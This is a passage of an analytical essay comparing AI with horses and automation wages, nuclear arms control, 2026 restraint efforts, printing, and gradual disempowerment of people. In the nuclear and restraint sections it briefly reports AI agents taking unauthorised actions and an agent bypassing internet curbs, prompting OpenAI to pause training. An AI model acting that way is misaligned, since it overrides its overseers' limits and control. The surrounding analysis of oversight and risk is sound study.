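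So there is work for the person, but the example also puts a ceiling on the wage. Answering ten letters saves the firm ten minutes of AI time. If the system costs $60 an hour to rent, those ten minutes cost $10, and the firm will not pay the person more than that. In general,

$$w \le r\,\frac{h}{a},$$

where $w$ is the hourly wage, $r$ the hourly price of the AI system, and $h$ and $a$ the number of letters that the person and the system can answer in an hour. If the price of the system falls to $6 an hour, the most the person can earn is $1. The comparative advantage in letters is exactly what it was before.

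Horses could not escape this ceiling. In 2015, Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* replaced "workers" with "horses" in a sentence by Mokyr and his co-authors. The substitution shows a gap in their reasoning, because horses still had useful tasks, but an extra horse was not worth its feed and care.

A wage of $1 need not mean poverty if the prices of the things the worker buys fall as well. As with the weavers, cheaper reports would not help the worker much if food and housing still cost the same.

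### Restrepo's model of the whole economy

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies this ceiling to a whole economy. (He discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) He assumes that AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. This goes beyond advanced AI, because it includes physical work. The amount of any task that gets done is

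$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha},$$

where $L$ is human labour, $Q$ the computing that goes into the task, and $\alpha$ the computing it takes to replace one unit of labour.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work that growth requires, so either more of it gets done or its price rises without limit. Producing food and energy, advancing science and keeping order are probably examples. (This differs from the earlier use of the word, since machines can speed up bottleneck work in his sense.) Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests hospitality, crafts and literature, and perhaps academic economics, as examples.

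In the model, AI ends up doing at least part of all the bottleneck work. If people and AI instead divided the bottlenecks between them, the work done by AI would grow with the supply of computing, while the work done by people would stay the same and limit total output. Firms would therefore move some computing to the people's tasks, because doing so would raise output.

If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run becomes

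$$Y = A(Q + H),$$

where $Q$ is now all the computing in the economy, $H$ is the computing it would take to replace all human workers, and $A$ is the output from one unit of computing. A worker earns $A\alpha$, the value of the computing that the worker saves. That wage stays the same as the economy grows, so labour's share of income is

$$\frac{H}{Q + H},$$

which shrinks towards zero as computing expands. Supplementary work that people keep offers no way around this. It pays less than the computing needed to replace it, since otherwise firms would automate it.

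The decline could take a long time. Restrepo puts all existing computers at about $10^{21}$ operations a second and one human brain at $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$. If replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain, replacing eight billion people would take between 80,000 and 8 million times the computing that exists. Computing would have to grow that much before the formula's ceiling on labour's share fell to one half. It grew about a thousandfold in the 16 years after 2007, and at that pace it would need roughly another 25 to 40 years. More efficient software would shorten this.

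Restrepo also finds that total wages never fall below their level before AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can do all work). He argues that some workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, and that a competitive economy would already be doing this if it raised output. Some skills can lose value even when total wages rise, and the loss can be sudden if firms automate the last task a skill was good for as soon as an algorithm can do it.

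Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if people and AI compete for something scarce, such as land or energy. For example, a zone without tractors would have needed about three acres of cropland to feed each horse, and that land had become more valuable for growing other things. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which is plausible for energy but less so for land where people want to live.

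Two replies to Restrepo reject his premise that AI can do everything. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an economy in which one essential kind of physical work always requires people. It assumes that people spend a fixed share of income on that work. If the share is 20 per cent, labour's share of income settles at 20 per cent and wages grow with the economy. If physical and cognitive work are harder to substitute for each other than this assumption implies, labour's share would rise. This protection lasts only as long as machines can't do the work. Farms likewise kept horses for weeding between rows until somebody built a tractor that could do it.

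*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the lasting bottleneck is human checking, because AI work that nobody verifies can look useful while doing damage. The need for checking keeps people employed if AI systems cannot reliably check one another, or if the law requires a person to take responsibility. The legal requirement would protect those jobs even if machines were better at checking, but legislators could repeal it.

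### What people have that horses lacked

Brynjolfsson and McAfee rely most on people's preference for being served by people. Customers return to a bar for the hospitality and go to a theatre to see human performers. This protection depends on demand for labour that customers want because a human does it. Horses kept some work of this kind. The United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, almost all for recreation. That was more than in 1960 but only about a fifth of the number on farms in 1918.

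Restrepo doubts that the preference for humans extends very far. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a superhuman AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Most would not, but the same parents might still pay to hear a human singer. Where customers insist on a person, computing can't substitute for one, so the wage ceiling disappears. Pay then depends on how much of their income people spend on human company and performance. In an economy where most income goes to the owners of computing, pay therefore depends largely on those owners' tastes.

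Firms' need for customers does not by itself protect people. Horses were, in effect, large customers too. Between 1880 and 1920 the draft animals on American farms ate the produce of about 22 per cent of all harvested cropland, and those in cities and mines another 5 per cent. When they disappeared, farmers turned the land to other crops and livestock, which almost certainly pushed prices down, according to Olmstead and Rhode. The lost demand hurt the sellers, but that did not save the horses. People whose buying power comes from wages can keep it only while their labour is needed. Income from property or government payments does not depend on that, but then people are protected by the property or the payments, not by being customers.

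Income from ownership does not depend on demand for the owner's labour. A horse's earnings went to its owner, whereas a person can own shares in the firms that run AI systems. But wealth is unevenly distributed. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population generally holds little more than 5 per cent of its wealth. Suppose that national income is 100, of which 60 is wages and 40 goes to owners, and that the poorer half receives a third of the wages and 5 per cent of the owners' income, or 22 in all. If output grows tenfold and everything goes to owners, the poorer half gets 5 per cent of 1,000, or 50. It is better off, although its share has fallen from 22 per cent to 5. If output grows less than 4.4-fold, it is worse off. People who own nothing get nothing in either case.

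Governments could spread the gains more widely. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) suggests that a small part of the extra output would be enough to compensate workers. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource like land. Alaska already does something similar with oil, which shows that such a scheme can work, but the $1,884 it paid each eligible resident in 2014 was not enough to live on.

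Alaskans approved the underlying fund by a vote of two to one. The right to vote is another protection that does not formally require anyone's labour. Leontief recognised this difference between people and horses, although Brynjolfsson and McAfee write that he missed important ones. He joked that if horses could vote, they would have got a very different settlement, and Congress might have paid for their pasture out of the military budget. He also proposed shorter working hours and income payments from outside the market.

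Unlike most handloom weavers, workers in democracies can vote. But they would still need a government that could tax the owners of computing, who might move their computers abroad. That government would also have to be willing to listen to people whose work it no longer needed.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people, unlike horses, can revolt. A strike works only if employers need the strikers. An uprising can work even if they don't, but it has often depended on soldiers and police refusing to suppress it. Restrepo counts policing and national security as bottleneck work, which AI eventually does in his model, so people who had lost their bargaining power at work might also lose the protection of such refusals.

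## Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb remains the clearest case of an abrupt technical jump. It upset the military balance in one summer, whereas American farmers took about 40 years to replace their horses with tractors. People also cite the bomb as a precedent when they fear that AI could kill on a vast scale. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but it is hard to tell how much of that is due to states' own efforts and how much to luck.

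### The jump of 1945

The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima weighed about 4.4 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, or about 3,400 times its own weight in TNT. The best chemical explosives of the time were less than twice as powerful as TNT, so there were no intermediate steps. A uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts when it splits, compared with about ten for a molecule of TNT when it explodes. The Hiroshima bomb carried 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, of which less than one kilogram split.

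The jump was smaller in destruction than in energy, because a single large explosion spends much of its force on buildings it has already flattened. The area $A$ that a blast destroys grows with yield $Y$ roughly as

$$A \propto Y^{2/3},$$

so 15,000 times the yield destroys only about 600 times the area. In 1946 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that 220 bombers carrying 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs could have done the same damage to Hiroshima. By that measure the new bomb was about 430 times as effective for its weight. American bombers could already destroy cities, too. In March 1945 about 280 of them set fire to Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people in a night.

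At first, then, the bomb was a break of degree, because it made an existing form of destruction far easier. In the 1950s it became a break of response, because countries could no longer meet a new weapon as they always had, by improving their defences and fighting on. An American hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini in 1954 was a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A defence that stopped nine bombers in ten was now useless, because the tenth could destroy a city.

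### The Baruch Plan and the treaties

Some of the bomb's makers foresaw the arms race. In the Franck Report of June 1945, scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory warned that other countries would soon have bombs and that a surprise attack on Japan would make international control harder, but the government went ahead with the attack.

A year later the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of the nuclear industry, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect countries for secret work. No great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the veto kept. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved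 Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

Baruch's attack on the veto gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse. But Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he was unlikely to open his country to foreign inspectors on any terms. Each government also wanted the other to take the irreversible step first, and neither could be sure of catching a cheat. Suppose that a state gains $G$ from successful cheating, loses $L$ if others catch it in time, and faces a probability $p$ of being caught. Cheating is a bad bet only if

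$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If a secret monopoly on bombs is worth nine times the penalty for getting caught, inspectors have to catch more than 90 per cent of cheats to deter cheating. Nobody could promise that in 1946. Once both sides had thousands of warheads, hiding a few gained a cheat very little, so less thorough inspection would be enough.

The United States and the Soviet Union both relied on deterrence, with each keeping enough weapons in submarines and silos to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. This was expensive, and the world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads in 1986, compared with about 12,000 now.

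The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments into modest agreements. The test-ban treaty of 1963 covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from outside. It left out underground tests, largely because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviets offered three. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without the bomb promised not to acquire it. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium to weapons.

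In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today, which is a considerable success. But Iraq ran a secret programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The superpowers first let inspectors into each other's missile bases under a treaty of 1987, 42 years after Hiroshima. Governments can also let arms treaties lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. When Donald Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin that November, the three agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

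### Institutions or luck

Several accidents came close to ending the record of non-use.

- In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An engineer at a government weapons laboratory later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding.
- In October 1962 American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and a senior officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.
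- In November 1979 screens at the American air-defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack. A training scenario had got into the live system.
- In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that it was a false alarm.

Optimists can count Petrov as part of a system that worked, since armies put officers in such posts to exercise judgement, while pessimists can say that another officer might have passed the alarm on. The 81 years without nuclear use are compatible with both readings. If the chance of nuclear use is the same every year, $q$, the chance of 81 years without it is $(1-q)^{81}$.

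| Chance of use in a year | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of another 100 years without use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 90% |
| 1% | 44% | 37% |
| 3% | 8% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 0.003% |

The record all but rules out a yearly risk of 10 per cent, but it is only about twice as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent as if it is 1 per cent. Those two risks imply very different prospects for the next century, and historians would need many Cold Wars, rather than just one, to tell them apart.

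If a nuclear war had killed everyone, no historians would be left to record it, so the absence of such a war doesn't show that the danger was small. This problem applies only to the worst wars. A single bomb dropped on Korea or Vietnam would have left plenty of historians, so it is evidence of restraint that American leaders considered using nuclear weapons in those wars and decided against it. Locks that require a code, and a direct line between Washington and Moscow from 1963, probably also lowered the risk of accidents, though nobody knows by how much.

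### The comparison with AI

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences. Both can do irreversible harm far beyond the country that causes it, and the knowledge behind both has peaceful and military uses. Makrehchi also lists nuclear weapons among the shocks that societies eventually absorbed, since ordinary life went on under deterrence and treaties. That is true so far, but Makrehchi treats survival as proof of good management, and the table above shows that it is weak evidence. Makrehchi accepts, however, that AI might bring similar catastrophic risks.

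Another part of the analogy is that rivalry between states will drive AI as it drove the bomb. The US Department of Energy has encouraged the comparison by calling for a "new Manhattan Project" to win the AI race, which Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* criticizes. The original project is an awkward model for a race. Its scientists feared a German bomb, but by late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near one. The work continued, which suggests that people can go on believing in a race after it is over. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left on grounds of conscience.

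Another parallel is that scientists warned early about both technologies. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility. The Franck group had little influence in 1945, although scientists' warnings about fallout later helped bring about the test ban. Heads of AI companies who warn about AI have more power than Franck did, because they can stop their own projects. They also have a commercial interest in being believed, or in rivals slowing down.

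Most differences between AI and nuclear weapons make AI harder to control. A bomb takes roughly 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 of plutonium, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the plants that make them are large and hard to hide. Makrehchi points out that AI models spread cheaply once a developer releases them, so treaties may be too slow. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, and governments do try to control them. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain chips and servers, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Controlling chips can limit who trains the largest models or runs many copies of them. But a thief can keep copying a trained model, whereas the amount of uranium stolen limits how many bombs it can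 make.

Bombs also have almost no civilian use, so a country can renounce them and still build nuclear power stations. The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty depends on that division. AI developers have no comparable division, because a model that finds software flaws can help people repair them or exploit them.

Unlike warheads, AI systems can pursue goals, which is the clearest difference in kind between the two. In all four accidents the danger came from people, faulty equipment or misleading signals, whereas AI agents have already taken actions that nobody authorised. Deterrence works on leaders who fear losing their cities. It could still restrain governments that use AI, but nobody knows what threat would restrain an advanced AI system acting for itself.

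### Tooze on private finance

In *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026), an October 2026 newsletter that quotes his *Financial Times* article of the day before, the economic historian Adam Tooze argues that historical comparisons for AI console people by placing them in a story whose ending they know. He rejects the comparison with the Manhattan Project because the state ran the bomb project, while today's dangerous technologies run on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He adds that the stock market would not have crashed if Washington had wound down the Manhattan Project.

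An abridged Arabic version of Tooze's article, *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new 'Manhattan Project'"), adds that American research spending moved from government to companies after the Cold War, and that technology firms first paid for AI with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the race intensified. Meta's planned data centre in Louisiana is an example of the financial engineering Tooze has in mind. According to New Left Review's *After AI*, a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl will own the $30 billion site, bondholders will supply most of the money, and Meta will mainly commit to a long lease.

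Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American spending on AI data centres will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63 per cent of national output a year. Railway building took up 2.24 per cent a year between 1870 and 1890. If the estimate is right, a government that halted AI development would also halt a large part of the country's investment.

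The best answer to Tooze is that the fair comparison is with the whole nuclear arms race, which lasted decades. A Brookings study that he himself cites put American spending on it at $5.5 trillion between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars. Much of this went to private contractors, who worked hard to keep Washington alarmed. Presidents still signed arms-control treaties, so private profit makes restraint harder but does not rule it out.

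Governments also keep power over private laboratories. In the summer of 2026 Washington had an AI model taken down on 90 minutes' notice, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #175*, and OpenAI got government clearance before releasing GPT-5.6, according to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*. A government could therefore hold back a dangerous model without stopping work on data centres. Even if there were a general bust, The Economist's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill* judges that the financial system could probably absorb it, because big technology firms have paid for much of the building out of profits.

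This only partly answers the objection. Mowshowitz thinks the takedown order rested on a misunderstanding, and the model was back within weeks. Arms contractors had one main customer, which could stop buying, whereas AI companies sell to the world and owe returns to investors. Washington has shown that it can briefly stop one model, but not that it would accept the cost of stopping the industry, which rises as AI companies borrow more.

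### Attempts at restraint in 2026

Companies and governments made four notable attempts at restraint in the second half of 2026.

| Attempt | Does it bind anyone? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | No | Partly, if evaluators get enough access |
| OpenAI's pauses | No | Hardly, apart from public releases |
| White House accord | No | Only through auditors that the companies hire |
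| US–China dialogue | No | They can see whether talks take place, but not whether military promises are kept |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Such evaluators could resemble resident nuclear inspectors, but only if they can see everything and speak freely. By November OpenAI had taken on evaluators, whom Mowshowitz called "somewhat embedded" in *AI #195*. Companies also lack good ways to check one another. Mowshowitz's *AI #189* mentions a prize of $5 million to $20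 million for helping laboratories do so.

OpenAI's pauses involved a real sacrifice. In August it announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, which *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes. In late September it paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders had to rely on the company's account of what had stopped, and OpenAI alone decided when to resume. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it may have fixed the problems or felt pressure from competitors, and a voluntary pause gives the public no way to tell which.

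The White House accord of 29 September is a single page signed by Trump and the heads of six companies. The companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, external auditors, and review by a committee of each company's own board. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and said they aimed to hold the board reviews by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make a broken promise easier to notice, but an auditor paid by the company is a much weaker check than an inspector the company cannot dismiss.

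Existing law could give the accord some force. The Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating several AI companies, can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. A new statute would be stronger. But Mowshowitz's *AI #191* reports that a leak in October revealed Anthropic had been offering Congress a draft similar to the proposed FRONTIER Act but weaker.

The dialogue between the United States and China began in September, when the two governments announced regular exchanges on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents, according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two sides also expected to share methods of testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in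 Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. In China's published account, Xi said more generally that AI must remain under human control. Trump then announced "joint guardrails" without giving details.

The incident channel has an encouraging precedent, because Washington and Moscow set up their direct line only weeks before they signed the test ban. But the new channel could also fail in a crisis. Beijing suspended an earlier hotline in August 2022 after the US House Speaker visited Taiwan, and contacts remained limited even after the two countries agreed to restore it in 2023, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The promise about military AI is even harder to verify. Satellites could count missile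 silos, but neither government has explained how it would check that a person, not a program, had approved the other's attack.

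## Printing, markets, bureaucracies and companies

Nuclear treaties depend on governments, which are artificial systems that no one fully understands or controls. Markets, large companies and the book trade are such systems too. Some social scientists conclude that AI is less new than it looks, because people have lived with systems like these for centuries. Their argument, unlike the one in "AI as Normal Technology", does not depend on technologies spreading slowly.

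In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that a large model is a way for people to use what other people have already found out, so it belongs with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and elections. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants. They therefore think the usual debate about whether large models are turning into intelligent agents starts from a mistake.

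Two of the four authors, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, took the argument further in *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay treats AI as the latest social technology, meaning an arrangement that processes information for many people at once. They write that the "Singularity" Vinge expected began two centuries ago, with the Industrial Revolution. Shalizi, writing as CRS (2025) on his own website, defines the narrower term "cultural technology" as a technology that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, as printing and sound recording did.

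### Prices, files and language models

The theory behind both papers comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research. Nobody can keep track of millions of strangers, so large societies rely on simplified pictures of themselves. Farrell and Shalizi call such a picture a coarse-graining, a representation that keeps a few features of something and discards the rest.

| | What goes in | What comes out | What gets lost |
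|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | What buyers and sellers know and want | One number | The reasons for it, and harm to outsiders |
| Government file | A household's circumstances | Entries under fixed headings | Anything that has no heading |
| Printed edition | Manuscripts that disagree | One text in many copies | The versions the editor rejected |
| Language model | A vast body of text | Probabilities of the next word | Much of what is rare in the text |

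The economist Friedrich Hayek explained prices with the example of tin. If a mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know why the price rose. They could not work out from the price alone that a mine had closed.

Editors of printed books had to choose among manuscripts and sometimes fill gaps. In 1516 the Dutch scholar Erasmus published the first printed Greek New Testament to go on sale. His only manuscript of the Book of Revelation lacked its last leaf, so he translated the missing verses back into Greek from Latin. Some of his guesses stayed in the standard text for centuries. The King James Bible still has "book of life" in a verse where nearly all Greek manuscripts have "tree of life".

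A language model summarises text by estimating how likely one word is to follow others. Its developers adjust the numbers inside the model until it predicts their training text well. The probability it gives to a passage of $n$ words is

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where each factor is the chance of the next word given all the words before it. To write, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model keeps the patterns and loses most of the passages, which is why Farrell and colleagues compare it to a compressed photograph. Where the patterns are thin it produces something plausible, rather as Erasmus did, although Erasmus knew he was guessing. A model is also much more flexible than a price. A trader can only read a price, while a user can have a model turn a contract into plain English or a complaint into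 verse.

All these summaries work best for common cases. Suppose an office must pay every household the same allowance, and 99 households need nothing while one needs £100. The payment with the smallest average squared error is £1, which is nearly right for the 99 but far too little for the other. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers and can treat unusual cases separately, so its errors are milder. But Farrell and Shalizi argue that every statistical model makes some trade-off of this sort. A program may also apply an old rule with high confidence to a strange case that might lead an official to rethink the rule.

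A summary can also favour one side. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain merchants sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that top-grade wheat must score at least 80 for quality and sells for $1.00 a bushel, while lower-scoring wheat sells for $0.80. A grain elevator buys 50 bushels that score 90 and 50 that score 70, for a total of $90. It mixes them to get 100 bushels that score 80, which it sells for $100. Farmers felt that the elevator owners were robbing them, but found it hard to explain how because the rules looked technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect citizens to have the same trouble with AI.

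They doubt that AI will give rulers perfect control of their officials. Leaders in Beijing have judged provincial officials by economic statistics, so the officials learned to manipulate them. If the leaders switch to reports written by a language model, officials can slant the documents the model uses. Under Mao, inflated harvest figures led the central government to take grain as surplus when there was no surplus, and more than 30 million people starved. An AI system that only repeats official doctrine could hide a disaster in the same way.

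The argument's weak point is the word "summary". In 2025 Farrell and colleagues judged that AI systems were very far from matching the human ability to act on a changing world and form new goals, though they saw no reason in principle why a machine could never do so. Since then developers have released systems that work alone for hours towards a goal someone has given them. These systems still contain a compressed record of human writing, but unlike a library catalogue, they also take actions that have consequences. The account fits present chatbots well and AI agents less well, and it may fit advanced AI badly.

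### What people did about printing

Johannes Gutenberg finished printing his Bible in Mainz in about 1455. By 1500, some 250 European towns had presses, which had printed more than ten million books. Printers sold indulgences and school grammars as readily as scripture. They also sold the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for hunting witches that was first published in the 1480s and went through more than a dozen editions by 1520.

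Religious conflict followed within two generations of the printing press. After Martin Luther attacked the sale of indulgences in 1517, printers issued perhaps 300,000 copies of his writings in three years. Rebels in the German Peasants' War of 1524–25 printed their demands too, and the princes' armies killed as many as 100,000 of them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also thinks it plausible that early printing contributed to the long series of wars that ended with the Thirty Years' War in 1648.

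The table lists some of the ways people tried to control the press or make it more reliable.

| Response | Year | Whom it mainly helped |
|---|---|---|
| The Pope requires approval of books before printing | 1515 | Church |
| The English Crown charters a London guild to run and police the book trade | 1557 | Crown and guild members |
| Rome issues its first Index of forbidden books | 1559 | Church |
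| The first scientific journals appear in Paris and London | 1665 | Scholars |
| England lets the licensing of books lapse | 1695 | Writers and readers |
| Britain passes the first copyright statute | 1710 | Authors and booksellers |
| The Royal Society starts asking referees for written reports | 1832 | Scholars |

Church and state reacted to printing within about a century, mainly to protect themselves. Printers hired scholars to correct their texts from early on, but journals and author's copyright took over 200 years to develop, and refereeing took nearly 400 to become routine at the Royal Society. Farrell and colleagues stress that people inside and outside the trade had to work for a long time to establish editors, peer review and libel law. Societies adapting to AI inherit all of these, but may have far less than 200 years to add to them.

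### Was the press the cause?

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in 1979 that the printing press itself changed how Europeans thought. Scribes introduced new errors with every copy, whereas printing gave readers in different cities the same page. Because astronomers could compare their observations with identical tables and publishers could correct mistakes in the next edition, knowledge could accumulate.

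Adrian Johns replied in 1998 that early printed books were far less dependable than that. Pirates copied them carelessly, copies of one edition differed, and readers often could not tell whether to trust a title page. He argued that people had to make print reliable through guild rules, reputations and scientific societies. If Eisenstein is right, AI could reshape society largely through its own properties, but if Johns is right, much more depends on the institutions people build around it, as Farrell and Shalizi would expect.

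Some statistical evidence suggests that the press helped Protestantism spread. The economist Jared Rubin estimated in 2014 that a city with a press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Rich or educated cities might have attracted both printers and Protestants, so he used each city's distance from Mainz to isolate the effect of the press. This method works only if distance from Mainz did not affect religion in other ways, but it may have, since German politics also protected Luther.

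Other cases show that the press was neither necessary nor sufficient for such an upheaval. In the early fifteenth century, before Gutenberg, the followers of Jan Hus in Bohemia broke with Rome and defeated several crusades. China and Korea had printed books for centuries without a comparable religious split. Jedlička calls inventions catalysts, which seems about right for print. Printing made a revolt against Rome much easier to spread, but people still had to want one and princes had to protect it.

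### States and companies as artificial agents

In *The Handover* (2023), the Cambridge political theorist David Runciman argues for continuity on different grounds. He starts from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an "artificial man" that people build for their own protection. A state can borrow money, make promises and fight wars, and its debts can outlive everyone who agreed to them. A company can do most of this too. Runciman regards both as artificial agents, more powerful and longer-lived than any human, and calls their rise the first singularity, which would make AI a second.

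Farrell and his co-authors disagree with him about whether such systems are agents. They think people talk about markets and states as if they were agents because stories about agents are easier to follow, and Farrell and Shalizi deny that such systems have intentions. The disagreement matters for AI because if states and companies are agents, people already have some experience of living with artificial ones. If they aren't, the history of bureaucracy shows how to live with a powerful system for summarizing information, but gives little guidance on a machine that pursues goals.

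The East India Company shows how long it can take to make an artificial agent answerable. English merchants founded it in 1600, and by 1803 it ruled much of India with an army of about 200,000 men. Parliament began to supervise the company in 1773, after a famine in Bengal and a financial crisis in London. It tightened control in 1784, but the Crown did not take over the government of India until 1858, after a great rebellion. The company's Indian subjects had almost no say in these decisions, unlike its British shareholders and critics.

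Later reformers had more tools. Legislators required companies to publish accounts and submit to auditors, and the United States created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934 after a stock-market crash. Elections and independent courts slowly made states more accountable too. In Britain, someone hurt by a careless government driver had no right to sue the Crown until 1947.

Most of these remedies act on people. A court can jail a company's directors, though not the company itself. Sometimes clerks leak documents, engineers resign, or soldiers refuse to fire. Runciman recognises that states and companies have always needed humans to carry out their decisions, and he worries about what they might do with machines that could replace those humans.

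### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turn this worry into the main argument against continuity. They accept that people have long lived among large impersonal systems, but think those systems have served people partly because they needed people to run. Voters and customers exert some control on purpose, but workers, taxpayers and readers exert more without trying, because a state or firm has to keep them alive, fairly healthy and reasonably willing. This unintended control is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

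The transition to advanced AI can go wrong even if no machine seizes power. Firms and governments hand tasks to AI one at a time because it does them better or more cheaply, and those that refuse lose out to rivals.

The argument begins with the claim that institutions treat people better when they need them. English history offers some support, since Charles I ruled without Parliament for eleven years but had to recall it in 1640 to pay for a war. But slave owners depended completely on the people they enslaved and still treated them brutally. The Black Death also had mixed effects after it made labour scarce in the fourteenth century. In England, wages rose and serfdom faded, while landowners in much of eastern Europe later bound peasants more tightly to the land. Being needed seems to help people only if they can also refuse to cooperate.

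The argument also requires AI to supply what people now supply. Kulveit and colleagues point out that printing never did this, because somebody still had to write the book. A language model can write one, and an AI agent can choose what its owner reads or buys, so a culture could depend less on human authors and human attention. Advanced AI would also supply much of the labour, and governments could tax its owners instead of wage earners. Police and soldiers would be harder to replace, because that would take robots as well as software. AI can't give consent on anyone's behalf, but a government that can watch and persuade everyone may need less consent.

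### Evidence from oil states

Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state will drift away from what its people want if it stops needing them. The nearest evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income from a natural resource rather than taxes. If taxpayers stopped paying, a government that raised 90% of its income from taxes would lose that 90%, while one that raised 10% from taxes and the rest from oil would lose only 10%.

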